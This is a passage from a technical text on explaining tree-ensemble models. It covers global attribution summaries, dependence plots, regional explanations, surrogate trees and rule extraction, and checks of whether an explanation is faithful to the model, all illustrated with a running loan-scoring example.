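Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers in the summer of 2020, nine of whom had used SHAP. All ten used mean absolute attributions somewhere in their work, although the interviews weren't specifically about global rankings. The developers used these averages to check that a model relied on sensible features, decide which features to examine closely, and tell colleagues what the model had learned. Some already knew that the average understates the importance of rare but influential features.

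The researchers then tried three other summaries of the same attributions:

- the range, which is the largest attribution minus the smallest
- the typical range, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile and so leaves out extreme cases
- the frequency in the top three, which is the share of people for whom the feature has one of the three largest attributions

On a model that predicts from 1994 census data whether a person earns at least $50,000, the summaries rank features differently. Capital gain has a higher mean absolute attribution than weekly working hours (0.73 versus 0.43), but it is in the top three for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. A minority of people with very large attributions raises the mean for capital gain. Capital loss ranks eighth by the mean but second by the range because of a few extreme values. In the loan example, the range breaks the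 tie because it is 2 points for missed payments and 3 for each of the other features.

Seven of the ten developers came back for a second study. Each first saw a notebook with the usual ranking and detailed plots for a model of either income or mortality, then a second that added the other three rankings. For each notebook, they said what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-specialist, and what they would check next. Five of the seven looked for features whose rank changed between summaries and treated the change as something to investigate. One traced capital gain's high rank to outliers. Another found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an implausible reading that probably meant missing or mistyped values.

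The extra rankings also made participants less certain that they understood the model, and one no longer knew which chart to trust. Okeson and colleagues had hoped participants would become less confident in the simple ranking, but the study didn't score anyone's answers, so we can't tell whether the more cautious participants understood the model better. The study had seven participants, who all saw the notebooks in the same order, so it is best read as a source of ideas. Participants objected mainly to the time involved, and one said that under the usual pressure in industry, it would be easy to skip the additional charts.

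The first notebook already showed the distribution of every feature's attributions, but participants still based their answers mostly on the few features at the top of the bar chart.

### Beeswarm and dependence plots

Those distributions appeared in a beeswarm plot, which gives each feature a row and each case a dot. The dot's horizontal position shows the attribution, its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low, and dots pile up where many cases have similar attributions. In the loan example, missed payments would form two piles, at −1 and +1, while debt and history would each form four. The plot therefore distinguishes features that tie in the ranking, but it doesn't show which other feature is responsible for the spread.

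A dependence plot shows one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis, again with one dot per case. If cases with the same value have different attributions, the feature interacts with another feature, and colouring the dots by a second feature can show which one. In the plot for high debt, the dots rise from −1.5 to +1.5 for applicants with a short history and from −0.5 to +0.5 for those with a long history. The colours correctly identify history as the interacting feature, but the rises of 3 and 1 differ from the real changes in score, which are 4 and 0, because half of the interaction counts towards history's attribution.

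Lundberg and colleagues used these plots to explain a mortality model built from 79 features of 14,407 people, who were followed for 20 years. In the beeswarm plot, many blood tests had low average importance but a long tail of large attributions, almost always towards higher risk. An abnormal result can greatly raise the predicted risk for the few people who have it, but no result lowers it nearly as much. A bar chart of average importance would rank these tests near the bottom and would not show their large effects on those few people.

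The dependence plot for systolic blood pressure reproduced the known rise in risk, and its vertical spread showed that high pressure added more risk early in life. Interaction values separated the part of this spread due to age and showed that the gap in predicted risk between men and women was widest at about 60. A second model predicted progression to end-stage disease in 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease. Its plot showed risk increasing at a systolic pressure of about 125. High white blood cell counts added more risk when blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, was also high. Lundberg and colleagues relate several of these patterns to existing medical research, which makes them more credible, but the plots show only what the models learned.

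### Monitoring a deployed model

The same approach can track a model after release if the attributions explain its error instead of its prediction. A negative attribution then means knowing the feature reduced the error, and a positive one means it increased the error.

Suppose the applicant with all three features has a true score of 6. Using the scores of all applicants as guesses gives an average squared error of 20, and the model's prediction has no error. Missed payments account for −5.33 of the −20 difference, and debt and history for −7.33 each. If a software fault records that this applicant has no missed payments, the prediction falls to 4 and the squared error becomes 4. The attribution for missed payments changes from −5.33 to +5.33, which identifies the faulty column.

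Lundberg and colleagues tested this on hospital records of 147,000 procedures with 2,185 features. They used the first year of data to train a model that predicted how long procedures would take, then simulated its use over the next three years. Partway through, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not noticeable in the model's overall error, but the plot for room 6 changed abruptly. They also found two problems they hadn't planted. A spike in the error attributed to the general anaesthesia feature came from a temporary configuration fault in the records system. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, reduced the error at first but later increased it, because new technology and staffing had changed how long one treatment took.

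The two unplanned discoveries are the stronger evidence, since nobody knew where to look. But the method needs true outcomes. A hospital has these soon after an operation, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan defaults. With 2,185 features, a hospital would also need an automatic alarm to flag the plots a person should look at.

### Explaining regions of the data

Another option is to divide the population into a few groups and summarise the model separately in each. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, start from the fact that global rankings often contradict one another. They show that partial dependence, Shapley values and permutation importance differ in how they count interactions. Partial dependence leaves them out, Shapley values divide them equally among the features involved, and permutation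 importance credits each of those features with the whole interaction. Using their squared versions of the three measures, the loan example gives:

| Measure | Missed payments | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Permutation importance | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The three measures agree if the lender splits applicants by credit history. The score is 2M + 4D for applicants with a short history and 2M for the rest. Missed payments and debt don't interact within either group, so all three measures assign 1 to missed payments in both groups, and assign 4 to debt in the first group and 0 in the second.

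History now scores zero in both groups because everyone in a group has the same value. Its effect is now in the split, so a reader who looks only at the two rankings will miss it. A regional explanation therefore has to include the rule that defines each group and the group's average score, which here is 3 for a short history and 1 for a long one. Splitting on debt would also have removed the interaction, but then debt would have scored zero in both groups.

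Laberge and colleagues' algorithm, FD-Trees, finds such splits automatically. It measures how far the model is from a sum of one-feature curves, tries possible splits, keeps the one that leaves the smallest total gap, and repeats this inside each group. They tested it on random forests and boosted trees for six datasets, with up to three levels of splits. Even random splits reduced disagreement, because predictions vary less in a smaller group and all the attributions shrink. FD-Trees reduced it more than either random splits or ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's predictions.

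For a forest that predicts hourly bike rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second, Shapley values ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. FD-Trees split on it first. The effect of the hour peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. For forests that predict income, FD-Trees first separated married from unmarried people. Being older lowered the prediction for married people but raised it for unmarried people, a difference that a single age curve would average out.

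Other methods use similar splits to reduce interactions, and *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) brings them into one framework. The framework can also search for groups in which features are nearly independent, so that the interventional and conditional ways of filling in unknown features agree. For a boosted model on the bike data, one level of splits left 30% of the disagreement between individual curves and partial dependence, two levels left 12%, and three left 4%. Given the result for random splits, some of this reduction probably comes from the groups being smaller.

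Three levels of splits can produce eight groups, each with its own ranking and curves. Reading them all takes more mental effort, which Laberge and colleagues accept in exchange for a faithful account. The effort is greatest when effects change gradually, because each split then reduces the interaction without removing it, and Herbinger and colleagues warn that many groups may be necessary. Their framework can also stop earlier, by leaving interactions between two features in place and splitting only to remove those among three or more. On the bike data, it then needs only the split on working days, and a plot for each group shows hour and temperature together. *Effector* (2024) describes a Python package for both global and regional effects.

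Laberge and Ahmad group features instead of cases in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*. If the lender treats debt and history as one feature, the features no longer interact. Every method then gives the applicant with all three features 1 point for missed payments and 3 for debt and history combined. The explanation stays short but no longer describes debt separately.

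Groups can also come from clustering. Lundberg and colleagues clustered people by their attributions, which produced groups with similar risk for similar reasons, such as underweight women aged 25 to 35. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, object to starting from Shapley values, because these can credit a feature that has no effect in a case's own region. An example is the +0.5 for a debt that makes no difference to an applicant with a long history. That value correctly compares the applicant with a population whose histories vary, but it is a poor guide to what matters for this applicant.

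R-LOCO retrains the model without each feature in turn and records how much worse each case's prediction becomes. It then clusters cases with similar losses and gives every member of a cluster the cluster's average importances. Because these averages come from retraining, they don't show which features the original ensemble uses. They also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. A cluster has no short rule defining it, as a tree's groups do, so it may be hard to tell an applicant which group they are in and why.

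### Models with a separate curve for each region

The regional idea can also be used to build a new glassbox model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces conditionally additive local models (CALMs). Like a model with only single-feature curves, a CALM adds up one contribution per feature, but a feature can have several curves, and simple conditions on other features determine which one applies. In the loan example, the model itself would contain the separate debt curves for short and long histories.

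Training has four steps:

1. The program trains an ordinary boosted model as a reference.
2. For features with strong interactions, it grows a small tree that splits the cases into regions where the feature's effect is nearly the same for everyone.
3. It keeps only the trees that noticeably improve an imitation of the reference model. If debt already splits on history, a second tree that splits history on debt is usually redundant.
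4. It boosts one curve per region, using the real outcomes.

On 24 datasets, CALMs never did clearly worse than an EBM without pair terms and did better on 11. Compared with an EBM with pair terms, they did clearly better on one dataset and worse on 11, with no clear difference on the rest. CALMs added about 8 curves to the single-feature model, while the EBM with pair terms added about 15 pair tables. The structure of the CALMs was fairly stable. When the researchers refitted the model on five overlapping parts of the data, 71% of features had the same tree in all five versions.

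In an online study, 25 people answered questions about how the hour affected predicted bike rentals. They got only 54% right with a CALM's curves and 34% right with an additive model's curve and heatmaps. The order of the two displays wasn't balanced, so practice may explain part of the gap. In a CALM, if temperature has one curve for night and another for day, changing the hour can also switch temperature's curve. The hour's plot marks where this can happen with a dotted line, and readers can't get the exact change in the prediction from that plot when the hour moves across the line.

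### Adding direction and uncertainty to the ranking

A team that needs one short table for the whole model can at least make it more informative. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) ranks features by mean absolute attribution, then fits a linear regression to the model's predictions using the top features, with every variable rescaled to the same spread. The table lists each feature's regression coefficient and confidence interval. For the regression as a whole, it gives the fidelity, which is the share of the variation in predictions that the regression reproduces, and a score for how stable the coefficients are across resamples of the cases.

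A feature can be important without having a clear direction. If risk is high at both very low and very high body weight, weight can rank first and still have a coefficient of zero. In a simulation with known effects, the regression always gave the right sign for features with linear effects, but 56% of the top-ranked features had no clear direction.

Kim and colleagues then explained random forests trained on seven real datasets. In the model of a power plant's output, every selected feature had a clear direction, and the fidelity was 0.98. In the bike rental model, 36% of the selected features had intervals that included zero, and the fidelity was only 0.40, so a list of positive and negative effects would describe that model badly. Stability needs its own score because the model of California house prices had a fidelity of 0.78 but a stability score of only 0.64, compared with at least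 0.88 on the other six datasets.

In the loan example, the table would have three identical rows, each with an importance of 1.0 and a coefficient of +0.5. The fidelity of 0.75 would be the only sign that the table leaves out the interaction between debt and history, which accounts for the missing quarter. The confidence intervals treat the trained model and the choice of top features as fixed, so they don't show whether the ranking would hold after retraining on new data.

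## Replacing the ensemble with a small tree or a set of rules

The regression in Kim and colleagues' table is a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to imitate the ensemble's predictions. A small decision tree or a list of rules can also serve as a surrogate. Unlike a plain regression, it can show that high debt counts only when the credit history is short. (LIME fits a surrogate too, but only around one case.)

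### How a surrogate works

Building a surrogate takes three steps:

1. The analyst runs a set of cases through the ensemble and records its predictions.
2. A training algorithm fits a small model to those predictions, ignoring the true outcomes.
3. The analyst runs fresh cases through both models and measures the fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's predictions match the ensemble's.

For yes-or-no predictions, fidelity is usually the share of cases on which the two models agree. For numeric predictions, it is often the share of the variance that the surrogate reproduces:

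fidelity = 1 − Σ(f_i − s_i)² / Σ(f_i − average f)²

Here f_i is the ensemble's prediction for case i and s_i is the surrogate's. The cases must be ones the surrogate wasn't trained on, because a large tree can memorise the predictions in its training data. High fidelity doesn't imply accuracy, since a surrogate can imitate a bad model perfectly.

A single rule is a fairly good surrogate for the loan score. It gives 5 to applicants with both high debt and a short history and 1 to everyone else, which are the average scores of the two groups. The rule is off by 1 point for every applicant, so its mean squared error is 1. The variance of the scores is 4, so the rule's fidelity is 75%. But the rule leaves out missed payments, which shift every score by 2 points. A loan officer who had only the rule would wrongly tell applicants that their payment record makes no difference.

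When features are correlated, a surrogate can make the opposite error and use a feature that the ensemble ignores. For example, if high debt and a short credit history always occur together, the surrogate can split on credit history without losing any fidelity, even if the ensemble uses only debt.

A rule can also have high average fidelity but fail on rare decisions. Suppose the lender declines only applicants who score above 5, who make up one in eight. The rule never gives a score above 5, so it approves everyone. It agrees with the ensemble on 87.5% of applicants but misses every refusal. Analysts should therefore measure fidelity separately for the decisions they care about. They should also expect it to be lower where the ensemble makes mistakes. In tests of *Forest-ORE* (2024), a rule-extraction method, the rules matched a random forest on 95% of the cases the forest classified correctly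 but only 74% of those it got wrong.

### Extracting a tree by sampling new cases

An ordinary tree algorithm soon runs short of data. Five levels of even splits divide 400 cases into groups of about 12. But a surrogate tree needs only the ensemble's predictions as labels, so a program can generate any number of new cases and label them with the ensemble. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, use these extra cases to grow more reliable trees.

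Their program first fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training data. To split a leaf, it draws new cases that meet all the conditions on the path to that leaf, gets the model's prediction for each, and picks the split that most reduces the Gini index. It always splits the leaf with the largest gain next, and stops when the tree reaches a set size. An older method by Breiman and Shang draws cases from the whole distribution and discards those that don't reach the leaf, so few remain for the deeper splits.

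The extracted trees had higher fidelity than ordinary trees in every comparison, though the gain varied. For random forests, the F1 score (a measure of agreement that balances missed cases against false alarms) rose from 0.945 to 0.957 on breast cancer data and from 0.818 to 0.900 on prostate cancer data. A drawback is that some invented cases may combine feature values that no real patient has, because features vary independently within each bell curve.

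The main example was a random forest that predicts diabetes risk from 384 features. The extracted tree showed that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, unrelated diagnoses such as a fungal nail infection lowered the predicted risk. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently, and that the doctor may have advised them on preventing diabetes. None of the features in this part of the tree were among the forest's 40 most important, so a ranking of the top features would have missed the pattern. The forest predicted the real diagnoses poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24.

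### Can people read the extracted tree?

Bastani and colleagues asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions about two surrogates for the diabetes forest. One was an extracted tree with 31 nodes. The other was a rule list with eight rules and a default, in which each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did. The order of the two was random, and participants could skip a question if they had no answer after a minute or two. For each surrogate, five questions asked them to:

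- predict the risk for otherwise healthy patients above a certain age
- say whether being above a certain age raises the risk
- say what further information the surrogate needs about a particular group of patients
- find the group in which a new diagnosis could raise the risk to high
- choose the patients that a stop-smoking programme should target

Participants answered more accurately with the tree than with the rule list (p = 0.02), although the tree was much larger. On the question about further information, 91% were right with the tree and 65% with the list. To answer correctly from the list, they had to notice that only its first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. In a second task, which used a program that balances a pole on a moving cart, the difference between a 15-node tree and a set of rules was not statistically significant.

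Bastani and colleagues had to adapt the questions to each surrogate, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. The questions tested whether people could read the surrogate, but reading it correctly is useful only if the surrogate is right about the forest. The researchers checked this for four of the five questions. The tree's correct answers all held for the forest, but one of the rule list's four did not, so someone who read the list correctly would have reached a false conclusion about the forest.

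### Collecting rules from the ensemble's own paths

Rules can also come directly from the ensemble, because the tests on the path to any node form a rule. The difficulty is choosing a few from thousands. *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees* (2014) collects the conditions from each tree, stopping at a set depth if necessary, since the most informative splits are usually near the top. It can discard the trees' own outcome values, which often come from only part of the training data. It then assigns each rule the most common outcome among the cases that satisfy it and arranges a few accurate rules in an ordered list.

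Rules from single trees can miss decisions that depend on several trees. If the lender declines scores above 5, the payments tree supplies the rule "missed payments" and the debt tree supplies "high debt and short history". Neither is enough for a refusal. Lal, Chen and Mithal (2022), in *TE2Rules*, combine nodes from different trees:

1. The program runs a sample of cases through the ensemble and lists every node that each case visits.
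2. Among cases with a positive prediction (here, a refusal), it looks for sets of one, two or three nodes that occur together. A set can be common only if all its subsets are common, so the program can skip most combinations.
3. It turns each set into a rule by joining the conditions on the paths to its nodes.
4. It keeps a rule if at least 95% of the cases that satisfy it have a positive prediction.
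5. It repeatedly selects the rule that covers the most positive cases not yet covered, until none are left.

In the loan example, sets of two nodes are enough to find the correct rule, which requires all three features.

Lal and colleagues applied the method to 50 boosted trees that predict which offenders have a high risk of reoffending. It found 316 rules and reduced them to 10. On test data, the 10 rules matched 94.9% of the model's predictions overall and 99.4% of its high-risk predictions. One rule, which applied to offenders aged 36 or under with more than two prior offences, covered 56% of the high-risk predictions. Another applied to African American men aged 22 or under with at most two prior offences. Each condition comes from a split in the model, so this rule is evidence that the trees use race. But the program breaks ties between rules at random, and a different selection from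 the 316 might not have included race.

On three datasets, inTrees and a method called deFragTrees had very high overall fidelity but did poorly on the rarer positive predictions. TE2Rules did better on these, but it produced more rules than inTrees and took somewhat longer to run.

### One tree that reproduces the ensemble exactly

A program can rewrite a shallow boosted ensemble exactly as curves and tables. For deeper trees, *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) builds a single tree that predicts the same class as the ensemble for every possible input. The ensemble's thresholds divide the feature space into boxes within which its prediction is constant. Its algorithm looks for the smallest tree that separates boxes with different predictions. It tries different ways to split a region, solves the same problem for each part, and stores the answers for reuse.

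Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of features. A quicker version guarantees the same predictions but produces about 20% more leaves than necessary. The exact trees can be large even for small forests. Vidal and colleagues used forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each:

| Dataset | Leaves in the whole forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after pruning |
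|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 |
| Reoffending | 47 | 120 | 31 |
| Credit risk | 47 | 71 | 16 |
| Average of all six datasets | 51 | 567 | 33 |

(These exact trees have the smallest possible depth. Minimising the number of leaves instead gives an average of 227.)

Many of the leaves cover combinations of features that no training case has. Pruning removes every split that has training cases on only one side. The pruned tree still matches the forest on all the training cases, but not on every possible input. Its average accuracy on test data was 80.3%, compared with 80.4% for the forest. A tree with 33 leaves could therefore replace these forests with almost no loss of accuracy, although that may not hold for an ensemble of hundreds of deep trees.

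### Grouping similar trees

A single small tree hides the differences between an ensemble's trees. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues, 2025) instead groups similar trees and summarises each group. The method treats each path to a leaf as a rule that allows a range of values for each feature. Two rules are close if they predict the same class and their ranges overlap. The distance between two trees is the average distance from each rule in one tree to its closest match in the other.

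The order of the splits has only a small effect on the measure. The two versions of the debt tree, one splitting first on debt and the other on history, are about 0.11 apart on a scale from 0 to 1.

For each group of trees, the program displays the features tested at each depth, the ranges used in the rules, and the most central tree. In a forest that identifies types of glass, the trees in two groups always tested barium first, while those in a third often started with magnesium or sodium.

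Two experts who regularly use machine learning tried the system on this forest. Both could find the most important features, judge the overall performance and identify the class with the most errors. They were less sure why the forest misclassified one type of glass, and one of them couldn't judge how well the groups represented the forest. Both struggled at first to understand how the grouping worked, and both relied heavily on the familiar drawings of individual trees. Their usability ratings were 70 and 82.5, compared with a typical score of 68. With two participants and no other display for comparison, the test could reveal design problems but couldn't show that grouping improves understanding.

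### Stability and size

A surrogate tree can be as unstable as any other single tree. In the loan example, all three features are equally good choices for the first split, so chance differences in a sample decide which one the algorithm picks. The choice affects what a small tree can show:

| Number of leaves | Fidelity if the first test is high debt | Fidelity if the first test is missed payments |
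|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 93.75% | 75% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

Generating more cases helps when one split is slightly better than the others. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees for the diabetes forest and compared them in pairs. With 2,000 sampled cases per split, 52% of corresponding nodes tested the same feature at the same threshold, and with 20,000 cases, 67% did. Breiman and Shang's method reached only 22% and 25%. Bastani and colleagues proved that their trees settle on a single result as the sample grows, provided that no two splits are exactly tied. The loan example doesn't meet this condition because it has tied splits.

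Drawing more samples from one ensemble doesn't show what would happen if a team retrained it on new data. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem for yes-or-no outcomes. The method grows a random forest that can split a numeric feature only at about ten fixed points, keeps the rules that appear in the most trees, and averages their outputs to make a prediction. These outputs come from the true outcomes, so SIRUS replaces the forest rather than acting as a surrogate for it. For survival on the *Titanic*, SIRUS produced seven rules, of which five or six typically stayed the same when the training data changed. Its AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.87 for a random forest.

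*Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2020) extends SIRUS to numeric outcomes and compares it with RuleFit, which uses a regression to select rules from boosted trees. Many of those rules are nearly identical, so small changes in the data can change which ones RuleFit selects.

| Dataset | Number of rules in SIRUS | Rules shared between refits, SIRUS | Rules shared between refits, RuleFit | Unexplained variance, SIRUS | Unexplained variance, random forest |
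|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 12 | 69% | 18% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Ozone | 11 | 62% | 22% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Computer hardware | 9 | 86% | 23% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| House prices | 6 | 82% | 19% | 0.30 | 0.13 |

SIRUS was far more stable than RuleFit on all four datasets, but for hardware and house prices it left more than twice as much variance unexplained as the forest.

To choose a surrogate's size, an analyst can plot its fidelity on new cases against the number of leaves or rules and look for the point where the gains become small. *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning* (2021) uses a score that rises with fidelity and drops sharply when the explanation gets too large. SIRUS uses the number of rules, up to 25, that best balances accuracy and stability.

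But a tree that stops growing when the gains become small can leave out an important feature. In the loan example, the tree that starts with debt makes its biggest gain at three leaves, before it has tested missed payments. Comparing the surrogate's features with a permutation ranking of the ensemble can show whether an important one is missing and more leaves are needed. *RuleExplorer* (2024) avoids discarding rules by arranging tens of thousands of them in a hierarchy that gives priority to rare, unusual ones, though this gives the reader more to explore.

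### Toolkits, and when to replace the ensemble

None of InterpretML's four blackbox explainers is a surrogate for the whole model, but a user can train one of the toolkit's glassbox models on the ensemble's predictions. The extension package Interpret-Community automates this with its "mimic" explainer. The Python package TE2Rules accepts random forests and XGBoost models with yes-or-no outcomes, according to its *Usage* page. SIRUS and inTrees are available as R packages.

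Fidelity also limits how much accuracy a team could lose by using the surrogate instead of the ensemble. If two classifiers agree on 95% of cases, their accuracies can differ by at most 5 percentage points. Any accuracy advantage the ensemble has comes from the other 5%, where the surrogate's explanation is for a decision the ensemble didn't make.

A team that trusts a surrogate enough to explain decisions with it should therefore test it against the true outcomes, including the rare ones. If the loss of accuracy is acceptable, the team should use the surrogate to make the decisions, because its explanations will then be exact. The team should also try readable models trained directly on the outcomes, which may do better. Rules also have a computational advantage. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva turned to rule-based models in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* because searching for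 feature values that guarantee a prediction often becomes too slow on large tree ensembles.

If the loss is too large, the surrogate can still give an overview of the ensemble, but the team shouldn't use it to justify individual decisions. An auditor assessing a supplier's model can't replace it, and should report the surrogate's rules along with its fidelity for each kind of decision.

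## Checking whether an explanation is faithful to the model

An analyst can measure a surrogate's fidelity directly by comparing its predictions with the ensemble's. Attributions have to be checked indirectly because they make no predictions. The easiest check is to add up the attributions and see whether they account for the ensemble's output. After that, an analyst can recalculate them under new conditions, plant effects of known size in the data, and remove the features that the explanation ranks highest.

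### Adding up the attributions

The base value and the attributions should add up to the prediction, and a gap means something is wrong with the calculation. If the total is 3 and the model's output is 0.95, the attributions are probably in log odds and the output is a probability. If the totals are wrong only for applicants with missing values, the explainer is probably sending those applicants down different branches than the model does.

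A correct total is only weak evidence that the individual numbers are right. For the loan applicant with all three features, an explanation that gave all 4 points to missed payments would still have the correct total. KernelSHAP always passes this check because the method forces the total to be correct. The check doesn't apply to LIME coefficients or permutation scores, which have no required total.

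### Repeating the calculation

LIME and KernelSHAP rely on random samples, so the first test is to rerun them with different seeds. If the top features swap places over ten runs, the analyst should draw more samples or report those features as tied. For interventional TreeSHAP, the test is to draw a new set of background cases. If the new set comes from the same population, any change in the explanation is noise, which larger sets reduce. Switching populations, such as from all applicants to approved applicants, can also change the explanation, but this is not a fault because the case is being compared with a different group.

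Stable feature attributions can still mislead. For example, path-dependent TreeSHAP returns the same values every time, even when they depend on which feature the trees happened to test first. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes the general point that a method can give stable answers to the wrong question.

Researchers also use "stability" to mean that similar cases should get similar explanations. It is one of 20 criteria that Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, collected from 65 studies. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measure it by changing a case slightly and computing:

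sensitivity = size of the change in attributions / (size of the change in prediction + a small constant)

Sensitivity can penalise a correct explanation of a tree ensemble, even though lower values are supposed to be better. Suppose two applicants have missed payments and low debt, and their credit histories fall one month either side of the trees' threshold. The model gives both a score of 2. For the applicant with the shorter history, the exact Shapley values are 1 for payments, −1.5 for debt and 0.5 for history. For the other applicant, they are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The attributions differ although the prediction is the same, so the ratio is huge. A high sensitivity is a reason to look at a case, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong.

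The most demanding way to repeat an explanation is to retrain the ensemble with a new seed or on resampled data and explain the new model. If the two explanations differ, each may still be faithful to its own model, because the models may work differently.

### Why equally accurate ensembles get different explanations

Suppose high debt and a short history carry nearly the same information. One training run produces an ensemble that relies mostly on debt, and another produces an equally accurate one that relies mostly on history. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of the features can then have all three of these properties:

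- faithful, so that it matches each model
- stable, so that it is the same for both models
- complete, so that it puts every pair of features in order

The theorem holds because a faithful ranking has to put debt first for one model and history first for the other, but a stable ranking can't do both. A ranking can be faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked. The theorem assumes only that such models exist, so it applies to any method of ranking features, including those in InterpretML and SHAP.

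The training algorithm affects how unevenly correlated features share credit. In gradient boosting, early trees that use one feature remove much of the error that the other could have explained, so later trees gain less from using the other. For two features with correlation ρ, *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the ratio between their attributions as 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 at 0.9. This formula needed an empirical correction, so it is better for showing the general pattern than for predicting exact ratios. In a random forest, each tree is trained independently, and the imbalances tend to cancel. An informal argument in the same paper suggests that the remaining imbalance shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trees.

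Averaging the attributions over many retrained models brings debt and history close to a tie. The average better describes what the data support, but a declined applicant got a decision from one model, so the explanation of that decision has to come from that model. The lender should still retrain a few times before explaining the decision. If debt and history keep switching rank, the lender shouldn't suggest that debt matters more than history for credit risk in general.

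### Recovering planted effects

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real ensemble in advance, but an analyst can create a case where it is known. The lender could keep its real table of applicants, replace the outcomes with scores from 2M + 4DH plus noise, then train the usual kind of ensemble and explain it. Keeping the real features preserves their correlations, which cause many of the problems.

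The check fails if the explanation ranks an unused feature highly or misses the interaction between debt and history. This can happen because the explanation is wrong or because the ensemble didn't learn the formula. To find out which, the analyst can change one feature at a time and look at the ensemble's predictions. If paying off debt lowers the predicted score by about 4 points for applicants with a short history and doesn't change it for the rest, the ensemble has learned the interaction, and an explanation that misses it is wrong.

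The analyst also has to decide what counts as a correct explanation. Raskutti and colleagues list several meanings of "irrelevant". A feature may be unrelated to the outcome, add no information beyond the other features, leave the best achievable accuracy unchanged, never change the model's output, or have no causal effect. If the table has a copy of the missed-payments column that the formula doesn't use, the trained ensemble may still split on the copy. An explanation that credits the copy can then describe the model correctly even though the copy plays no part in the formula.

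Some importance measures are rarely zero. According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), a common global version of Shapley importance, which divides predictive performance among the features, is zero only for a feature independent of both the outcome and every other feature. A planted noise column correlated with income would therefore get some importance even if the calculation were exact.

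A related test is to shuffle the outcomes, retrain the ensemble and explain it again. The explanation should change completely. If the same features still rank highest, the ranking reflects something other than what the ensemble learned, such as how many different values each feature has.

A method that passes a test on simulated data can recover effects like those the analyst planted, but the real outcomes may involve interactions that the analyst didn't think to plant.

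### Removing the top-ranked features

A deletion test removes features from a case in the explanation's order of importance, starting with the most important, and records the prediction after each removal. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change quickly at first. An insertion test starts with all features removed and adds them back in the same order. The explanation fails if its order does no better than a random one.

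The program can't really leave a feature blank, so it fills in another value, and the choice affects the result. For the applicant with all three features, Shapley values rank debt and history above missed payments. The table compares that order with one that removes missed payments first:

| Replacement and order of removal | Start | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Average after removals |
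|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all applicants: debt, history, payments | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| Average over all applicants: payments, debt, history | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Zeros: debt, history, payments | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Zeros: payments, debt, history | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

A lower average means a faster fall. The Shapley order does better when the replacements are averages, but the two orders tie when the replacements are zeros. Velmurugan and colleagues warn that results on tabular data often change with the settings of the test, so a good score may be due to the test instead of the explanation. Running the test with two kinds of replacement is a simple precaution.

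Passing this test also doesn't show that the sizes of the attributions are right, because the test uses only their order. The path method and Shapley values divide the points between debt and history differently, but both produce the sequence 6, 4, 3, 2 when averages replace the removed features. The test therefore can't detect the path method's bias towards lower splits.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in how they fill in unknown features. They measured how uncertain the model became instead of how far its output moved. No version was best on every measure. Filling in zeros gave the best deletion score, but its rankings didn't align with those of versions that use real cases. Versions that concentrated credit on a few features did better at insertion but were more sensitive to small changes in the case.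 The scores didn't predict which explanations fraud analysts found clear.

Some researchers test an explanation by removing the features it ranks highest and retraining the model. This avoids strange combinations of values, but a correct explanation will seem to fail if it ranks a duplicated column first, because the retrained model can use the copy.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said methods disagreed if they chose different top features (21 people), gave a feature opposite signs (19) or put the top features in a different order (18). Almost all said that the numbers assigned to features weren't comparable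 between methods.

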